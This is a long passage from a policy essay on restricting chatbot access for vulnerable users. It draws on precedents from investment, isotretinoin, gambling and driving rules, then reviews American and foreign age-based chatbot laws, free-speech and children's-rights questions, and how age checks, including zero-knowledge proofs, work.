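American securities law uses wealth as a proxy for investors' ability to protect themselves. Companies that sell shares privately, without the disclosures that a public sale requires, may sell freely only to "accredited investors". A person can qualify by earning more than $200,000 a year or by having more than $1 million besides their home. Because these tests don't measure financial knowledge, a well-paid surgeon who has never bought a share can invest, but an economics lecturer who earns $90,000 usually can't.

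The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, set these amounts in the 1980s and has not raised them with inflation. The share of households that qualify rose from about 2% in 1983 to 18.5% in 2022, according to the SEC's 2023 review, without any decision that more households could bear the risk. Since 2020 people with certain financial licences have also qualified, and in 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let anyone who passes an exam qualify.

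EU law already requires firms to ask about a customer's knowledge and experience before selling a complex investment without advice. If the product seems inappropriate, the firm must warn the customer but may still sell it. British rules are stricter for some high-risk investments, including cryptocurrencies. A customer who fails the assessment can't invest, but can take it again.

Losses on contracts for difference suggest that the EU's questions protect few people. These contracts are bets on the price of something, such as a currency, and customers usually make them with borrowed money. Firms had been required to ask the questions for years when the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, reported in 2018 that 74 to 89% of retail accounts typically lost money. Either most customers passed and lost money anyway, or they failed and ignored the warning. ESMA responded by limiting how much any retail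 customer could borrow, however knowledgeable, rather than by making the questions harder. The loss figures don't show how many people the questions put off, and some customers may have known the odds and bet for fun. Even so, testing whether customers understand a product gives them little protection if most of them lose money on it.

### Medicines and the iPLEDGE programme

A doctor decides whether a patient can safely take a prescription-only medicine. Isotretinoin, a treatment for severe acne, is restricted much more strictly because taking it during pregnancy, even briefly, can cause severe birth defects. *Isotretinoin Background and Regulatory History* (Epps, 2023) describes how the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tightened the rules in stages, with a warning in 1984, a voluntary education programme in 1988, stickers on prescriptions in 2001, and a compulsory registration system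 called iPLEDGE in 2005.

Doctors, pharmacies and patients must all register. Under the original rules, a woman who could become pregnant had to use two forms of contraception or commit to abstinence, take a pregnancy test every month, answer questions about the risks, and collect each prescription within seven days. This is close to an ideal access condition because there is a single known danger and an accurate test for it.

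Researchers have not shown that iPLEDGE prevents more pregnancies than the sticker system it replaced. In *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*, Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011) followed 8,344 women treated with isotretinoin by the health care provider Kaiser Permanente in California from 2004 to 2008. Pregnancies exposed to the drug fell from 3.11 to 2.67 per 1,000 courses of treatment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There were only 29 such pregnancies, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of almost two-thirds to an increase of about 60%.

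Kaiser Permanente's own earlier program suggests why testing may achieve little. *A risk management program aimed at preventing fetal exposure to isotretinoin* reports that pharmacies there began to require a negative pregnancy test before dispensing the drug. More women took the test, but the exposure rate was 0.21% before the change and 0.23% after it. The most common cause was that patients didn't use two forms of contraception. A woman who tests negative today may become pregnant next week. Similarly, a chatbot company that screened users for suicidal thoughts when they signed up would miss those who developed such thoughts later.

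Pregnancy rates in other countries are similar. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* reports that under iPLEDGE, the American registry, 3 to 5 of every 1,000 patients became pregnant each year after the first few years. Canada has a voluntary programme, and *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* cites a study that found 3.1 to 6.2 pregnancies during treatment per 1,000 users there. In Germany, where European rules also require monthly tests and contraception, Reinold, Kollhorst and colleagues (2024) identified 178 exposed pregnancies among 50,936 users, or about 3.5 per 1,000, in *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age*. These studies counted pregnancies in different ways, so their results can't be used to rank the systems. But if iPLEDGE prevented most of the pregnancies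 that occur under a voluntary programme, the rates would probably differ more.

The burden of iPLEDGE on patients is easier to see. A woman who did not collect her first prescription in time had to wait until 19 days after her pregnancy test and take another. Lindsey Crist of the FDA, who spoke at the same meeting as Epps, reported that 173,311 patients entered this "lockout" between March 2017 and September 2022. Patients reported at least 12 pregnancies during it, or about one for every 14,400 women who had to wait. A precaution can therefore affect thousands of people for each case it catches. The lockout may still have been justified, because a severe birth defect is far worse than a delay in treating acne.

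In December 2021, iPLEDGE moved to a new website that failed to merge old records properly, and many doctors, pharmacists and patients could not log in. As a result, many patients who had passed every medical test could not get their treatment. The call centre could not cope, according to the FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*. The FDA proposed two temporary fixes, but the manufacturers, who run the system, said they could not feasibly introduce either one quickly. A month later they reported that most users had regained access.

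The burden of iPLEDGE may also fall unequally. *Differences in isotretinoin start, interruption, and early termination across race and sex* (Charrow, Xia and colleagues, 2019) compared 209 white patients in the Boston area with 209 non-white patients of the same sex and similar age. Among non-white patients, 12.0% had their treatment interrupted and 43.5% stopped early, compared with 4.8% and 30.1% of white patients. Missed appointments, missed collection dates and computer problems were together the most common reasons for interruptions. But they explained few of the early endings, and the study had no comparison group outside iPLEDGE, so other obstacles may account for much of the gap.

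In February 2026 the FDA approved looser rules. It ended the 19-day wait, so a woman who misses her collection date can take another test at once. Doctors may also let patients test themselves at home once treatment has begun. This saves trips but makes cheating easier, since one study during the pandemic found that 15.7% of 89 patients had falsified home tests, for example by sending in stock photographs. The American Academy of Dermatology had campaigned for the changes since the 2021 failure, and 300 of its members wrote to the FDA in 2023.

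| Product | Trait | Test | Consequence | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol (U.S.) | Age under 21 | Appearance or identity card | No sale | Death rate rises 9% when the limit ends |
| Online gambling: Gamstop | Own wish to stop | Registration | Exclusion from licensed sites | 75% say they stopped gambling online; no comparison group |
| Online gambling: financial checks | Financial difficulty | Spending, then credit records | Fewer promotions, deposit limits | 97% of checks automatic; effect on harm unknown |
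| Driving: graduated licensing (U.S.) | Inexperience, with age as proxy | Age, exams and time | Limits on night driving and passengers | Fatal crashes down 26% at 16, up 12% at 18 |
| Private investments (U.S.) | Ability to bear losses | Income or wealth | No sale, with exceptions | Share of households admitted rose from 2% to 18.5% |
| Complex investments (EU) | Knowledge | Questions | Warning | 74 to 89% of accounts lost money on one product |
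| Isotretinoin (U.S.) | Possible pregnancy | Pregnancy tests and registration | No drug until requirements met | No significant fall in exposed pregnancies compared with earlier system |

### When such restrictions work, and whether chatbots qualify

Of these restrictions, the drinking age and graduated driver licensing have the best evidence of preventing serious harm. Comparing them with the others suggests five conditions for a workable restriction: the product has one well-understood danger, the test predicts who will suffer or cause that harm, people have few substitutes, the check is cheap and open to appeal, and an institution is accountable for errors. No precedent meets all five. Alcohol, for example, is easy to get through friends. Meeting several of the conditions isn't always enough either, since the restrictions on isotretinoin do so and have still achieved little.

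Alcohol harms people in several ways, but most of these harms become more likely the more a person drinks, so anything that reduces drinking helps. Chatbots also pose several dangers, but time spent using one is a poor measure of risk. Two hours of algebra practice is not twice as dangerous as one, and ten minutes of bad advice about chest pain could kill someone. A limit designed for one danger can also make another worse. Keeping a bereaved lawyer off a chatbot at night might reduce her dependence on it, but it would also take away whatever comfort or information she was getting.

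Harm from chatbots is harder to predict than car crashes, because insurers and governments have recorded crashes by the driver's age for decades and nobody has comparable figures for chatbots. Even good figures would not settle whom to restrict, since older drivers caused three-quarters of serious collisions in Northern Ireland. The British financial checks on gamblers are a more promising model, because they look for debts after unusual spending and don't treat everyone in a group as a problem. A chatbot company could look for signs of trouble in the conversation and let people exclude themselves, as Gamstop does. But those signs would be harder to interpret than a recorded loan default, because a remark about wanting to disappear may be a joke, a song lyric or a plan.

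Chatbots are easier to replace than licensed casinos. A gambler who has signed up to Gamstop has to look for an unlicensed casino, and only 8% of its users said they had used one. Someone shut out of one chatbot can open another in a minute, and a determined user can download a free model that no company monitors. A law that bound every company would reduce these substitutes but not eliminate them. A lack of substitutes can also do harm. Patients put up with iPLEDGE because isotretinoin is the only drug that the FDA has approved for nodular acne, but a patient wrongly shut out has no approved alternative. A lonely teenager would be in a similar position if he were shut out of every chatbot.

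A wrong restriction is also more serious for a chatbot than for most of these products. A customer refused wine loses an evening's drinking, but a person refused a chatbot loses a tutor, an adviser, a companion and a source of information, and may have wanted only one of them. The check must therefore be more accurate than a cashier's glance, or much easier to correct. People who fail a driving test know it, usually learn why, and can book another, but a chatbot company can silently move users to a more cautious version, and they may never find out.

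Accountability is weakest when one body runs a restriction and another is responsible for it. In 2021 the FDA required iPLEDGE and the manufacturers operated it, and for weeks neither restored access for everyone. For now, a chatbot company usually chooses the trait, runs the test and handles the complaints. Courts may make it pay damages for failing to restrict a vulnerable user, as the families suing OpenAI hope, but an adult who wrongly loses a feature has little reason to sue. A company that faces lawsuits only for failing to restrict people will tend to restrict too many. Britain's Gambling Commission has recognised this risk and told gambling companies that it doesn't want them to close accounts as a "knee-jerk reaction" to a financial check.

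### The pharmacy inside the shop

Defenders of access conditions can reply that a company can restrict the dangerous uses of a general-purpose chatbot and leave the rest open to everyone. A supermarket sells bread to anyone, but it asks for identification when someone buys wine and keeps some medicines behind a pharmacy counter. On this view, a company could give everyone help with algebra and require proof of age for romantic roleplay.

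This is a good reply, and the precedents support it. Graduated licensing lets a 17-year-old drive to school but limits driving at night with friends. Under the financial checks, a gambling company stops sending a customer offers but still lets him gamble. Narrow restrictions also make errors less harmful, since an adult mistaken for a minor would lose only romantic roleplay. The five conditions are also easier to meet, because romantic roleplay has fewer dangers than a whole chatbot and a company can switch it off without affecting the rest.

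The comparison works less well for ordinary conversation. A pharmacist knows what is in each box of medicine before anyone asks for it, but a chatbot writes each answer on request, and the same answer can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. Most people should be able to ask about losing weight without restriction, but a girl recovering from anorexia should not. Conversations also change subject. Adam Raine first came for help with schoolwork, which no company would have restricted.

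British supermarkets sell paracetamol, which is deadly in overdose, only in small packs, whoever the customer is. A chatbot company could likewise give everyone a safer answer about fasting or medication, and check identity only for the few features it can cleanly separate. Neither measure would help the lawyer much if she is harmed by the habit of talking to a chatbot every night, because no single conversation would seem to need restricting.

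## Age as the dividing line in chatbot law

Most American laws and bills that restrict chatbots only for certain users define those users by age. Age is a crude proxy for self-control, experience and the ability to tell when a chatbot is wrong, but legislatures keep choosing it because it has practical advantages.

### Why lawmakers use age

Age is easy to establish, because passports and birth certificates already record it and nobody has to examine the user. Proof that someone is an adult also never goes out of date, and a 17-year-old knows when the rule will stop applying to him.

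An age rule is also hard to abuse. An official who judges people's maturity can favour those he agrees with, but he has no such discretion over a date of birth. An age rule also restricts nearly everyone for the same number of years, while a rule about schizophrenia might restrict a few people for life.

These are good reasons to prefer age to vaguer tests, provided companies can check age accurately enough, but they don't show which age is right.

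### Whom a line at 13, 16 or 18 gets wrong

In the two best-known cases, Sewell Setzer died at 14 and Adam Raine at 16. A rule for under-13s would have covered neither boy, and a rule for under-16s would not have covered Raine when he died. A rule for under-18s would have covered both, but it would also cover confident 17-year-olds and the many teenagers who use chatbots only for schoolwork or to look things up.

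The line at 13 comes from American privacy law, which requires websites to get a parent's consent before knowingly collecting personal data from younger children. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wanted New York to use the same line for chatbots. Writing for the association in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, Sepe (2026) argued that this would avoid restricting teenagers' access to information. But Congress chose 13 for a law about data, and a child old enough to share personal data without a parent's consent may not be ready for a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner.

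Psychologists have found that different abilities mature at different ages. In 1982 Weithorn and Campbell gave 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 hypothetical decisions about medical and psychological treatment. The 14-year-olds generally did as well as the adults, while the 9-year-olds understood and reasoned less well. Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. On average, cognitive capacity reached adult levels at about 16, but psychosocial maturity, which includes self-restraint and resistance to peer pressure, did so only after 18.

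A 16-year-old may therefore weigh the facts about contraception as well as an adult does, but find it harder to close the app when a chatbot is simulating romance. This supports allowing access to information at a younger age than simulated romance, instead of setting one age for the whole product. However, neither study involved chatbots, and both describe averages, while some 14-year-olds have more self-control than some 30-year-olds.

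Vulnerability follows age even less closely. Solmi and colleagues (2022) combined 192 studies and estimated that, of people who develop a mental disorder, about 35% do so before 14, 48% before 18 and 63% before 25. A line at 18 therefore misses about half of first onsets, as well as adults whose illness began in childhood and continued. In British data, Orben and colleagues (2022) found that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at ages 11 to 13 for girls, 14 to 15 for boys, and around 19 for both. If chatbots had similar effects, a line at 13 would end protection for boys just before they became most sensitive, and a line at 18 would end it for both sexes about a year before the later sensitive period. But social media may be a poor guide to chatbots, and the study could not prove that heavier use caused the lower satisfaction.

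An age cutoff does not protect vulnerable adults, such as a bereaved lawyer or a man entering a manic episode, so it can at best be a partial answer to the problem of vulnerable users. Lawmakers have written age rules in several ways.

### Barring minors from companion chatbots

The strictest American proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, as his office announced in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The amended bill, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), would bar everyone under 18 from companion chatbots.

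The law would take effect 180 days after enactment. On that day, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account, and they could reopen an account only after verifying that the user was an adult. They could rely on an identity document, age information held by a bank, app store or device maker, or another commercially reasonable method, but not on the user's word alone. They would also have to repeat the check periodically. The government could seek up to $250,000 for each violation.

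As introduced, the bill required an account and an age check for every user of every general chatbot, even though it barred minors only from companions. The committee confined the checks to companions, so a 40-year-old asking about tax would not have to prove her age. This is a large improvement, but it depends on telling companions apart from other chatbots. The bill defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and that has a persistent character, responds to the user with affection, or responds to the user's "emotional disclosures". ChatGPT might count as a companion when someone tells it about her divorce. A company could make its teenage version respond less warmly, or decide that excluding teenagers was safer than arguing about the definition. Civil liberties and privacy groups have called the bill's language overly broad, according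 to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

The GUARD Act would also protect adults in a small way. Every chatbot would have to tell users at the start of each conversation that it is not human, and remind them regularly that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. The baker who trusts ChatGPT too much would see these notices, but he might soon stop reading them.

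A narrower ban, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), would have stopped companies from offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably do certain harmful things, such as encourage self-harm. Because almost any chatbot can occasionally produce a harmful answer, few companies could have been sure of complying. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, fearing it would amount to a total ban for minors.

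### Checking age or protecting everyone

On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, which lets children use companion chatbots under restrictions. The statute, which GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 1119* (2026), lets companies choose between determining each user's age and giving every user the protections meant for children.

The law applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) point out that a chatbot can meet this definition without being designed for companionship, so the law will probably cover some general-purpose chatbots.

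For apps, companies will mostly learn a user's age from the device. Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, parents enter a child's age when they first set up a phone, tablet or laptop, and no photo identification is required, according to The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws*. The operating system then signals to each app whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. A developer that receives this signal legally counts as knowing the user's age range. A website opened in a browser may get no signal, in which case the company must use a method that meets the state's rules for social media. The draft of those rules allows facial analysis and identity documents, but not a birth date that the user types in.

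Companies can either check ages or protect everyone. By default, a child's chatbot must not remember earlier conversations or send push notifications, and it must stop after one hour at a sitting and two hours a day. A company that protects everyone must apply these settings to adults too, and may not change them until it actually knows that the user is not a child. Few companies will want to cut off a paying customer after two hours, so most will presumably check ages.

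A company can also exclude children altogether. It must then check ages and publish how it does so, but it avoids the risk assessments, audits and most other duties. Some companies may find this cheaper than building a safe version for teenagers, in which case the law would lead them to impose the kind of ban that Newsom vetoed.

Companies that let children use their chatbots must take reasonable measures against fourteen kinds of behaviour, including expressing romantic interest in a child, flattering a child excessively, claiming to be conscious and discouraging a child from taking health worries to a suitable adult. Parents can relax the default settings or block the chatbot entirely for a child under 16. The law therefore gives parents less control over older children, which fits the developmental evidence better than treating everyone under 18 alike.

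It also partly covers the case of the girl whose father hits her. Companies may still give children age-appropriate information about abuse. If a child seems about to attempt suicide, the company must alert a parent whose account is linked to hers or connect her directly to a crisis line. It need not alert the parent if doing so could put her in serious danger. But another clause requires the company, where practicable, to notify a parent once it knows that a child has seriously harmed herself because of the conversations. That clause has no exception for a dangerous parent.

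Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue too. Most of the duties begin on July 1, 2027.

### Banning features for children and for unchecked users

On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a New York bill that bans certain chatbot features for minors, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Although its title mentions companions, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, which clearly includes ChatGPT. It exempts customer service bots, other single-purpose tools and companies' internal systems.

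Companies may provide twelve "unsafe" features only after establishing that the user is not a minor. Five involve posing as a person: suggesting that the chatbot is human or has feelings, claiming a relationship with the user or authority over them, offering personal opinions or emotional appeals, deceiving minors about whether it is a machine, and any similar feature the attorney general adds by regulation. Four more are flattery, unprompted questions about the user's emotions, using health or personal details from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago, and putting engagement above safety. The last three are promoting or facilitating self-harm, eating disorders or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy or isolation; and sexually explicit material.

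An adult who has not proved her age gets the same chatbot as a child. A company can take a user's word that she is a minor, but not that she is an adult. It must offer more than one way to verify age, including at least one that either doesn't require government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Starting January 1, 2027, two months after the signing, the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

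Some of these bans would be hard to object to, but the limit on memory could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose the girl recovering from anorexia tells ChatGPT about her illness on Monday and on Wednesday asks how to lose weight. New York's law would forbid the chatbot to use what she had told it, so it might give her the ordinary diet plan that makes a relapse more likely. California also turns off memory by default, but allows a chatbot to use information necessary for a child's safety. New York's legislators could fix the problem by adding the same exception.

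Other bans are hard to interpret. If a chatbot asks a withdrawn boy whether he is thinking of hurting himself, that could be an unprompted question about his emotions or a direct response to what he wrote. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council, a New York employers' group, warned in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill would effectively ban minors from general-purpose tools. The final law lets companies keep teenage users if they remove the prohibited features. But a company that can't tell whether "great question" counts as flattery may exclude teenagers anyway to avoid the risk.

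### When the company must know the user's age

In many states, the rules for children apply only when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. This spares adults from age checks, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid learning which users are minors. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October accuse it of doing much the same.

Colorado's legislators tried to remove the incentive without restricting adults whose ages haven't been checked. Their law, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), requires companies to estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods. The duties towards minors begin only when the company knows that a user is a minor. It must then, for example, stop the chatbot from simulating emotional dependence and offer parents tools to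 manage the account. An adult whose age the company can't determine keeps the full version in Colorado but loses twelve features in New York.

| | GUARD Act (federal) | California SB 1119 | New York S9051B | Colorado HB26-1263 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Companions, for the ban and age checks | Any capable of sustaining a relationship | Almost any that holds a conversation | Public services that mainly simulate conversation |
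| Who gets the restrictions | Minors and unchecked users | Minors, or everyone | Minors and unchecked users | Known minors |
| Main restriction | No access | Time limits, no memory by default, safer behaviour | No "unsafe" features | No sexual content or simulated dependence |
| Maximum penalty | $250,000 per violation | $15,000 per affected child | $25,000 per violation | $1,000 per violation in the bill as introduced |
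| Status | Passed committee in April 2026 | Signed; most duties start July 2027 | Signed; starts January 2027 | Signed; starts January 2027 |

Colorado's penalty comes from the original bill, the General Assembly's *HB26-1263*. The maximum penalties are not directly comparable, because a court could count one conversation with one child as several violations.

By July, 12 states had passed some kind of law on consumer chatbot safety, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. A company that serves the whole country might follow the strictest law everywhere, so New York's law could determine what a chatbot may say to a teenager in Ohio.

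### Leaving the decision to parents

Another approach lets parents decide. Ambrose writes that the CHATBOT Act, a bill by Senators Cruz and Schatz, would also let parents disable rewards and push notifications. In July, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced another bill that combines parental safeguards with a ban on romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

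Italy has gone further with an AI law, adopted in September 2025, that requires children under 14 to have a parent's consent to use AI systems. Teenagers aged 14 to 17 can consent to the use of their own personal data if the company explains that use in a way they can understand.

A parent can treat a sensible 13-year-old differently from a reckless one. But the survey by McClain and colleagues suggests that some parents don't know their teenager uses a chatbot, so they won't adjust its settings. Parental consent rules also fail a child whose father hits her.

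### What Congress has done

None of the federal bills has become law. On June 29, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The bill would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but its age checks are for online pornography. Supporters said that states could still adopt stronger protections, but 44 state attorneys general warned that the bill could limit their power to enforce such protections.

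On August 5 a Senate committee unanimously approved a different package centred on the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The act would make online platforms responsible for designing their products with children's safety in mind, a duty that the House left out. The package contained four proposals, some about chatbots, and several senators had called the House bill "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. By November 17 the two chambers had still not agreed, and senators hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

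### Rules in other countries

Australia restricts content rather than whole products. Since March 2026, companion chatbots capable of producing sexual or self-harm material have had to check users' ages before providing it. A 15-year-old can still use a chatbot for algebra without an age check. The requirement comes from industry codes that the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, registered in September 2025. Fines can reach A$49.5 million.

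China's internet regulator proposed a broader set of protections in a December 2025 draft of its rules on human-like AI services. The draft required a guardian's consent before a minor could use a chatbot for emotional companionship, and required companies to switch suspected minors to a special mode and let them appeal. It also protected adults whom Western age laws do not cover. Companies would have to encourage elderly users to name an emergency contact, and a person would have to take over the conversation if any user expressed a clear intention to commit suicide.

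Britain's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another, but it left gaps for chatbots that only talk to one person. In February 2026 the British government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The EU's AI Act bans the exploitation of children's vulnerability but sets no minimum age for using a chatbot. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, with access from 13 if parents consent.

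### Free speech

American age rules must also comply with the First Amendment, which protects minors as well as adults. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the state may protect children from harm but has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". The Court found that California's studies showed a correlation between violent games and aggression but did not prove that the games caused it. The law also restricted children whose parents did not object to the games.

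Most of the evidence that chatbots harm young people is also correlational or consists of individual cases. The GUARD Act also makes no exception for parents who approve of a companion. California's newer law is safer on this point because parents can adjust its default settings.

The Court was more favourable to age checks in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). It upheld, by six votes to three, a Texas law that requires websites to verify ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Adults have a right to see such material, but the majority held that the state can make them prove their age first, because minors have no right to see it. The case for checking ages is therefore strong for sexual roleplay but much weaker for opinions or compliments, which minors have a right to hear from other people.

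Defenders of the new laws can reply that chatbots are products, and that time limits, notifications and memory are product features rather than ideas. They can also cite the Garcia case, in which Judge Conway was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. But she did let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, and because the case settled, no higher court will review her decision. The main duties in California, New York and Colorado have not yet taken effect, so it is uncertain how courts will treat them. The California and New York laws are severable, so a judge could strike down New York's ban on flattery and leave its ban on encouraging suicide in place.

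### Children's rights

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children rights to protection, information and a say in decisions that affect them. Every UN member except the United States has ratified it. In 2021 the committee that monitors the convention explained in its General Comment No. 25 how these rights apply online.

The committee supports robust age checks for products that are illegal for children to use, provided the checks protect children's data. But it also wants governments to respect children's evolving capacities, meaning protection should change as a child becomes more able to decide for herself. It says safety technology should keep harmful material from children without restricting their access to information. This counts against a single rule for everyone under 18 and in favour of California's distinction between younger and older teenagers.

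General Comment No. 25 also says that a child should not need a parent's consent to use online counselling or preventive services. Some teenagers use ChatGPT for counselling, although it is not a counselling service and the comment was not about it. A parental consent rule that covers every AI system has no exception for these teenagers.

### The dispute over mandatory checks

Ambrose objects that mandatory age checks inconvenience adults and make companies collect more personal information. Ambrose also opposes content restrictions, legal time limits and blaming flattery, and so would reject much of what California and New York have enacted.

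Ambrose prefers an alternative, the child flag, which Congress would require every operating system to offer. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content if they found it. Nobody would ask adults their age, and a chatbot company would learn only that a user is a child.

This differs from California's system mainly in what happens when parents do nothing. California requires an age for each account, while a child's device without a flag would look the same as an adult's. The flag would almost never wrongly restrict an adult, but it would miss every child whose parents hadn't heard of it or hadn't set it, and those children may need protection most. The flag would also leave open which parts of an ordinary conversation count as age-restricted, which New York settled with its list of twelve features.

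Child-safety groups want companies, rather than parents, to be responsible for keeping children safe. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) supported New York's bill because it would hold companies accountable for unsafe features. More than 300 mental health practitioners in the state also endorsed the bill, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for it. The groups' best reply to Ambrose is that a rule against flirting with children achieves little if a 12-year-old can get around it by typing a false birthday. The endorsements show only that many professionals are worried, since the law has not yet had any effect they could measure.

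The reply is persuasive for romantic roleplay, which adults may reasonably want and children should not have, but less so for the worst items on New York's list. No adult benefits from a chatbot that promotes suicide, so a company doesn't need to know a user's age to prevent it. Yet S9051B protects a depressed 19-year-old from that only until she proves she is an adult. After that, she must rely on other laws, such as an earlier New York statute that requires companion chatbots to refer users of any age who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

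## How age is checked and how often the checks are wrong

A rule for minors works only if someone can tell who is a minor. New York's law gives adults the full chatbot only after the company has established that they are not minors, and premise 3 of the argument for restricting people requires a test that identifies the right people. Age should be easy to check, because nearly everyone has a recorded date of birth. If companies often get age wrong, they will probably be worse at judging grief or self-control.

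Researchers have paid less attention to errors in age checks than to rights or privacy. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 publications on children's age assurance, which means any method of establishing a user's age. Of these, 52 discussed rights and access and 46 discussed privacy, but only 25 discussed accuracy, error or fairness. Researchers also used "age verification" for everything from inspecting a passport to accepting a typed birthday. Either can lead a company to record that a user is over 18, although the passport is far better evidence.

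### Five ways to establish an age

The simplest method is self-declaration, in which the user types a date of birth or ticks a box. A child can defeat it by lying, but it is free and identifies every child who tells the truth. ChatGPT still uses it as a first check. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 gets the teenage version.

Age verification relies on an authoritative record. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, or lets a phone read the document's chip. Often the user also takes a live selfie, which the checker compares with the document's photograph to stop, for example, a boy from using his mother's licence. Alternatively, the user can log in to a bank or government service that already has their date of birth and have it pass on their age. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026)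 rates both methods as highly reliable. Their main weakness is that some people have no suitable record. German law requires an identity card only from the age of 16, so a 14-year-old there may be unable to prove that they are over 13.

Many people also refuse age checks, and even an accurate check achieves little if the people it is meant for switch to another service to avoid it. Lueks and colleagues cite a British poll in which large majorities supported age checks in principle, but only 37% would show proof of age to use social media.

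Age estimation needs no documents. Software trained on faces of known age estimates a person's age from a photograph or short video. Voices and movements can also be used, but most systems use faces. Lueks and colleagues rate the reliability of this method as low to medium.

Age inference estimates a user's age from their behaviour, such as what they search for, when they are active and whom they know. The user doesn't have to do anything, and the company can keep checking, so it may notice when a child takes over an adult's account. But the method is weakest on new accounts because they have little history. It is also poor at distinguishing close ages, such as 15 and 16. Lueks and colleagues found no clear data on how well it works and suggest using it mainly to decide who needs a better check.

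Parental consent is hard to verify because a website has to identify the child, find out who the legal parents are, and confirm that the adult at the keyboard is one of them before asking for consent. In many countries, official documents rarely record the relationship in a way that would help. Parental controls avoid this problem because the parent sets up the child's device in person. They work well if parents use them, but Lueks and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 47% of parents made full use of the controls on their children's phones. OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission but does not check for it at sign-up, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

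### Who learns what from the check

Whichever method is used, the result has to reach the chatbot company. Lueks and colleagues describe three ways to do this, which they call architectures.

In an online check, the company sends the user to a third party just before granting access, and the third party reports back. The third party therefore learns which service the person wants to use, and Lueks and colleagues think this leak is close to unavoidable. They advise against online checks, except where a platform infers age from data it already has.

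In a device-based check, a phone or computer establishes its owner's age once and then sends it to each app. California's system of age signals works this way, although the age is whatever the parent entered. The app receives very little information about the user, but it has to rely on the age the device reports.

A credential is harder to fake. Suppose the bereaved lawyer wants to prove to a chatbot company that she is over 18 without giving her name. Her bank, which has already checked her passport, sends her phone a digital credential containing her name and date of birth. The bank signs the credential by adding a number that only the bank can produce but anyone can check. If she forwarded the whole credential, the company could tell it was genuine, but would also learn her name.

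Her phone instead sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the company that a statement is true without revealing why. A standard illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who suspects they are identical. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would be guessing, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

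Similarly, the lawyer's phone uses algebra to prove that it holds a credential with a valid signature from the bank, and that the credential's date of birth is at least 18 years ago. The company learns that both statements are true, but doesn't see her birthday, her name or the signature itself.

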